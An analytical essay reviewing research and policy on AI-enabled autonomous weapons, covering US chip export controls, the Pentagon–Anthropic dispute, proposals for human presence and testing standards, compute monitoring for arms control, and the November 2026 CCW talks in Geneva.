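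The controls tightened again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up elsewhere.

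In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions on "super intelligence" technology. It referred to national security in general but didn't mention weapons. The most likely motive is rivalry over general AI, in which autonomous weapons are at most one concern among many.

Both countries have also restricted people. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers from institutions it links to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between companies, universities and the army. This restriction fits the paper's theory best, but it predates the paper and covers far more than autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields" or with ties to the Communist Party. Three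 months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Immigration politics and trade talks seem to explain these changes better than concern about autonomous weapons does.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported early in 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials reportedly feared that the travellers might give away secrets, or that the Americans might detain them for leverage in negotiations. This looks more like the Cold War treatment of physicists, but the secrets belonged largely to commercial AI companies.

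The forecast of government censorship has less support. After universities worried that the chip rules might affect teaching and research, BIS stated in 2023 that its limits on helping China's chip industry don't cover published information or fundamental research. The January 2025 controls on model weights applied only to closed models. AI research has become less open in one important way, because leading companies no longer explain how they build their best models, but this was mostly their own choice. OpenAI, for example, cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023.

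### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

The authors' slides also predicted that AI companies would become potential defence companies, and this has largely happened. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, made in 2018 after employees protested. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. They were discussing competition over AI as a whole. No government forced Google to drop the promise, which was the kind of limit the authors want companies to set.

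The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerns autonomous weapons much more directly. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then turned to OpenAI.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, which the government had made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

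Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected governments to restrict AI to keep it from rivals. In this case, a government punished a company for trying to restrict what the government could do. This supports their broader worry that military demand will put pressure on civilian AI, but it wasn't censorship, and it concerned a commercial product rather than academic research.

It also shows that setting public limits can be expensive for a company, and not everyone thinks companies should set them. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who contributed to the collection by Langlotz and colleagues, argues that an unelected company shouldn't set defence policy. Zegart compares Anthropic to the maker of an F-35 fighter part that demands a veto over how the air force uses the plane. Zegart also thinks a strict rule about human control could be dangerous if only a machine could react fast enough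 to intercept a nuclear missile. Curt Langlotz, a professor of radiology, agrees that companies shouldn't decide military strategy, but says the government shouldn't threaten a company's existence because it dislikes the company's values.

The F-35 comparison is strongest when a company has already sold its product without conditions. A company that states its conditions before signing is only declining some of the work, and the government can buy from someone else, as it did. The government's ability to switch suppliers limits what one company can achieve alone, but companies can influence each other. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, notes in the same collection that OpenAI followed Anthropic in ruling out domestic surveillance after the idea proved unpopular with the public.

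## What should governments do, and what have they done?

In the 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask governments never to send autonomous weapons into combat without people, to agree on how much autonomy is acceptable, and to tell the public far more about the weapons they build and use.

### Keeping people on the battlefield

Simmons-Edler, Badman, Longpre and Rajan call for a ban on "human-independent use", sending autonomous weapons into combat with no meaningful human presence. To meet this requirement, people could fight beside the machines or carry out separate operations in the same area. Manufacturers would not design weapons for places without friendly humans, and armies would not field units made up only of machines.

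If soldiers' deaths restrain governments, as the authors argue, then a government that has to send soldiers along with its machines is still restrained. The authors add that soldiers on the ground can show a commitment to the laws of war and make an occupation more humane.

Simmons-Edler et al. don't say how many people their rule should require on the battlefield. If an invasion that once needed 50,000 soldiers now needs 500 and many robots, and each soldier is in as much danger as before, the invader can expect only a hundredth of the deaths. To keep war as politically difficult as it was, the rule would have to keep thousands of soldiers in danger whether or not the army needed them.

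The philosopher Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that a country fighting a just war has a strong moral reason to use such weapons if they reliably comply with the laws of war. Remote control already protects drone pilots from death, and Riesen thinks autonomy would also protect people from the psychological and moral harm of killing. The weapons might eventually let armies fight with non-lethal force, which would spare enemy soldiers and civilians too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite Riesen but don't answer this argument.

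Nobody thinks an army should give up body armour so that its government will think harder before going to war. The authors could reply that armour only makes a soldier's death less likely, whereas a robot removes the soldier altogether, and that soldiers also benefit if there are fewer wars. But this reply works only if the rule prevents enough wars, and the evidence about the political cost of war is mixed. The reply is weakest for a country defending itself, because its soldiers would run the extra risk in a war the rule had failed to prevent.

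Ukraine is such a country, and its army has already tried attacking without infantry. In December 2024 a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade said the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said its drones and robots had made Russian soldiers in a fortified position surrender without Ukrainian infantry. Both accounts come from the units themselves, which had reason to advertise their success.

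People steered these machines largely by remote control, and the operators of such machines usually work close enough to the front to be in danger, so the proposed ban might have allowed the attacks. The attacks suggest that robots can sometimes take a position without infantry. But Ukraine was still losing many soldiers elsewhere, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a government could fight a whole war this way.

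A narrower rule might forbid governments from sending all-machine units into another country. Ukraine could still defend its own territory with robots, but the rule would restrain the invasions that worry the authors most. It would be hard to apply, since defenders sometimes counterattack across a border, as Ukraine did in Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and invaders usually claim self-defense.

### Levels of autonomy, and the ban the authors would prefer

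The authors also want policy experts to agree on levels of autonomy and on the level at which a weapon needs regulation. They think clear levels would reduce tension between rivals, and that governments should set that limit before anyone uses weapons that exceed it, because it is much harder to make armies give up weapons they already use.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally like an international ban on weapons that make a lethal decision without a person directly involved at the moment of firing. But they believe that when they wrote, weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere were already doing this, and the major powers had committed themselves to autonomy. They therefore plan for a world where these weapons spread and governments can still influence how armies use them.

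Simmons-Edler and colleagues may be too sure that widespread use of autonomous weapons is inevitable. They themselves recall that in 2001 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, which proved far too ambitious. In November 2026, activists said that drones had struck targets independently in a few conflict zones but that widespread use had not begun, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

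Much of the paper's argument would still apply under a well-enforced ban on autonomous weapons, because remotely controlled robots also keep their owner's soldiers out of danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they describe would occur even under strict human control, as long as machines replaced soldiers. The ban would mainly limit the size of a robot army, since each attack would need a person's attention.

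Human approval might not require much attention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human-in-the-loop" used to suggest hands-on remote control, but can now mean that someone presses "go" with little idea of what the software is doing or why. They cite an April 2024 report in the Israeli magazine *+972* about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The magazine's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one officer could review 180 targets an hour, so requiring human approval would barely limit the number of attacks. The Israeli military disputed the report.

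### Public reporting

Fewer soldiers on the battlefield means fewer witnesses, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to publish detailed reports on what their autonomous weapons can do, where they use them and what happens. Independent watchdogs and journalists would have guaranteed access, and some watchdogs would work inside the command centres.

The enemy can read the reports too, so if an army admits that its targeting software fails in fog, the enemy will attack in fog. Reports on results would be easier to publish than reports on capabilities. Some months later, an army could say how many strikes it had carried out, how many a person had approved and how many civilians had died, without revealing much that an opponent could use. But governments that are likely to hide war crimes are also unlikely to let anyone check the figures.

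### What if a rival refuses?

In a statement at the end of the paper, the authors consider an aggressive power that rejects all limits. Over years or decades, its fully autonomous weapons might become impossible to counter with conventional forces, human-controlled AWS or nuclear deterrence. The authors concede that other countries might then need such weapons too, but say that this outcome is far from certain and that their claims about war and research don't depend on it.

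That is true of their claims about what autonomous weapons do, but less true of their advice. Weapons take years to develop, so a government would have to start before its rival was unbeatable, while the danger was still hypothetical. Almost any government can imagine a rival that is close to unbeatable. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which they had accepted when they felt safer, because of the threat from Russia.

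The authors take some comfort from an Ipsos survey of 2020–21, in which about 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country where a majority supported them. But the survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and opposition seems to depend on what people think their rivals are doing. Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) found that Americans became more supportive when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. Opposition might therefore fall in the situation that the authors' concession describes.

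### A treaty, existing rules, or agreements between rivals

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a binding treaty. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch points to growing reports that armies are already using weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and to the legal, ethical and security problems these weapons raise. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and regulate the rest.

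In their 2025 sequel, Simmons-Edler and colleagues group the Red Cross and the campaign under "blanket ban", which overstates what the Red Cross wants. The difference matters for the 2024 argument because a treaty like the one the Red Cross proposes would probably still allow some machines that attack tanks and radar stations, and these can also replace soldiers.

Defenders of existing US rules point to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It relies on testing, training and review by senior officials, and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Supporters consider this more practical than direct human control when a weapon has to react faster than a person can, or when a swarm is too large for anyone to follow.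 But the directive gives the officials who apply it a lot of discretion. The 2025 sequel notes that the directive requires new checks after a "substantial" update to an AI model but doesn't define "substantial".

Founders Pledge favours another approach, confidence-building measures, in which rivals keep their weapons but share information or agree on how to behave, so that an accident is less likely to start a war. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. A similar agreement for drones would address the risk of clashes between countries of similar strength, which the paper raises, but it would not protect a weak country that a strong one wants to invade.

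Simmons-Edler et al. (2024) share the campaigners' ideal but expect something closer to the confidence-building approach. Their proposed ban on human-independent use doesn't fit either approach well, because it is meant to ensure that the side that owns the weapons still risks losses in war.

### The authors' 2025 sequel

The sequel appeared at NeurIPS, another of the largest machine learning conferences. It proposes a new category, AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems (AI-LAWS), and a system belongs to it if it meets two criteria:

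- It needs machine learning to function, and this brings risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar places.
- At least one capability that depends on machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some degree of autonomy and with or without human oversight.

The category leaves out the Harpy but includes Lavender, even though Lavender doesn't fire anything and a person approves its suggestions. This improves on definitions that depend on whether a human is in the loop, because an army can't escape regulation by adding someone to click "yes". The paper then makes five proposals.

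| Proposal | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, and ban or tightly limit its use for nuclear advice | Mistakes could be catastrophic and happen very fast |
| Develop international standards for testing AI-LAWS | Weapons may fail in conditions unlike those in their training or tests |
| Ban "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers | These systems invent things, and people trust them too much |
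| Clarify when civilian AI models, data centres and staff become lawful military targets | Armies may use the work of civilians who don't know about it |
| Have universities and companies declare limits on military work | Defence ties can restrict publishing and hiring |

This list omits the ban on human-independent use that the 2024 paper proposed. The authors also no longer ask for a person to be involved every time a weapon fires. They reject fixed human-in-the-loop rules for low-level decisions and want countries to define sufficient oversight by how well a weapon performs in tests. They don't want a treaty to set the standards, because the technology changes too fast. Instead, they propose a voluntary group of countries that would keep revising them, much as engineers revise internet standards. Each government would test its own weapons, so it wouldn't have to share sensitive details.

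There is a good case for this, because testing can measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target, while twenty seconds of human attention may add very little safety. But rare mistakes are hard to find by testing. If a weapon makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 attacks, there is about a 90 percent chance that none will occur in 100 test attacks. An army would need about 3,000 tests without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, and that would apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Rival governments would also have to trust the results of each other's tests.

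The bigger problem is that testing doesn't address the danger described in the 2024 paper, that starting a war can become more tempting as the weapons get better. Unreliable weapons can also start a war by accident, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. But a government that followed the sequel's advice would reduce the risk of accidental war and might increase the risk of deliberate war.

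### Monitoring military computing power

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) discuss how one government could check that another was keeping to any limit on autonomous weapons. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, and presented their position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, at ICML. They call the 2024 paper a "crucial foundation" and repeat its three recommendations to governments.

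The model for verifying limits on these weapons is nuclear arms control, where inspectors can often measure something physical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent for software, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will fire without human permission. Researchers can't yet determine what a model will do from its inner workings with enough certainty to satisfy a suspicious rival.

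Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest monitoring something easier to measure, the computing power that armies use for AI. They hypothesize that risk rises with computing power more reliably in military systems than in AI generally, which researchers would need to test. If it holds, countries could agree on limits and build tamper-resistant equipment to enforce them. Because the limits would apply only to military AI, civilian research could continue as before.

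The 2024 paper advises governments to avoid "futile" restrictions on AI hardware and software, and shows that a self-targeting drone can run on a small, cheap chip. Monitoring is different from an export ban, but a monitoring threshold based on computing power would also overlook weapons that use little of it. It might catch a very large model that advises generals, which is closer to what Fujimoto and Benz have in mind, but miss thousands of Lancet drones.

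Even for large models, monitoring only the military would be difficult. Suppose a company trains a general model with 10²⁵ operations, and an army then uses 10²³ more to adapt it for planning attacks. Inspectors who counted only the army's computing would see about 1 percent of the total. To see the rest, they would have to monitor civilian data centres, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote their paper partly to prevent such intrusion into civilian AI.

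Fujimoto and Benz admit that the time for AI arms control may not have come. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system, largely because the same research can serve medicine or war. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. But they give a good reason why countries might want even their enemies to keep humans in charge, which is that a person may catch a machine's mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't trust the warning and reported it as a false alarm.

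### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons and has 128 member countries. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. For three years, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on what a future agreement might contain.

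The group made some progress on defining autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft with provisional consensus, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This is the nearest governments have come to the agreement on autonomy that the 2024 paper called for, though it sets one threshold instead of several levels and doesn't single out machine learning. The group's chair told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down".

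Support for going further was growing. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, had called on CCW members to work towards completing the text "with a view to future negotiations". In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By the middle of the CCW's Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November, the campaign counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

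Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on such an agreement. Løvold (2026) describes what happened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an article from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they haven't agreed on.

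Supporters then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". In the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, countries would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

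The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of a stronger deal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but, as ABC News reported, admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

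The new wording goes a little further than the old. The expert group's previous mandate, quoted in United Nations (2025), was to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument". Countries have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. But they haven't decided whether it will be legally binding or prohibit anything, and Russia or the United States can still block it at the end.

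The Future of Life Institute has given up on negotiating through the CCW. It titled its 2026 statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration: "We must take the issue elsewhere."* Governments frustrated with consensus have done this before, negotiating separate treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW is likely to produce, but it would probably not bind the countries best able to invade a weaker one with such weapons.
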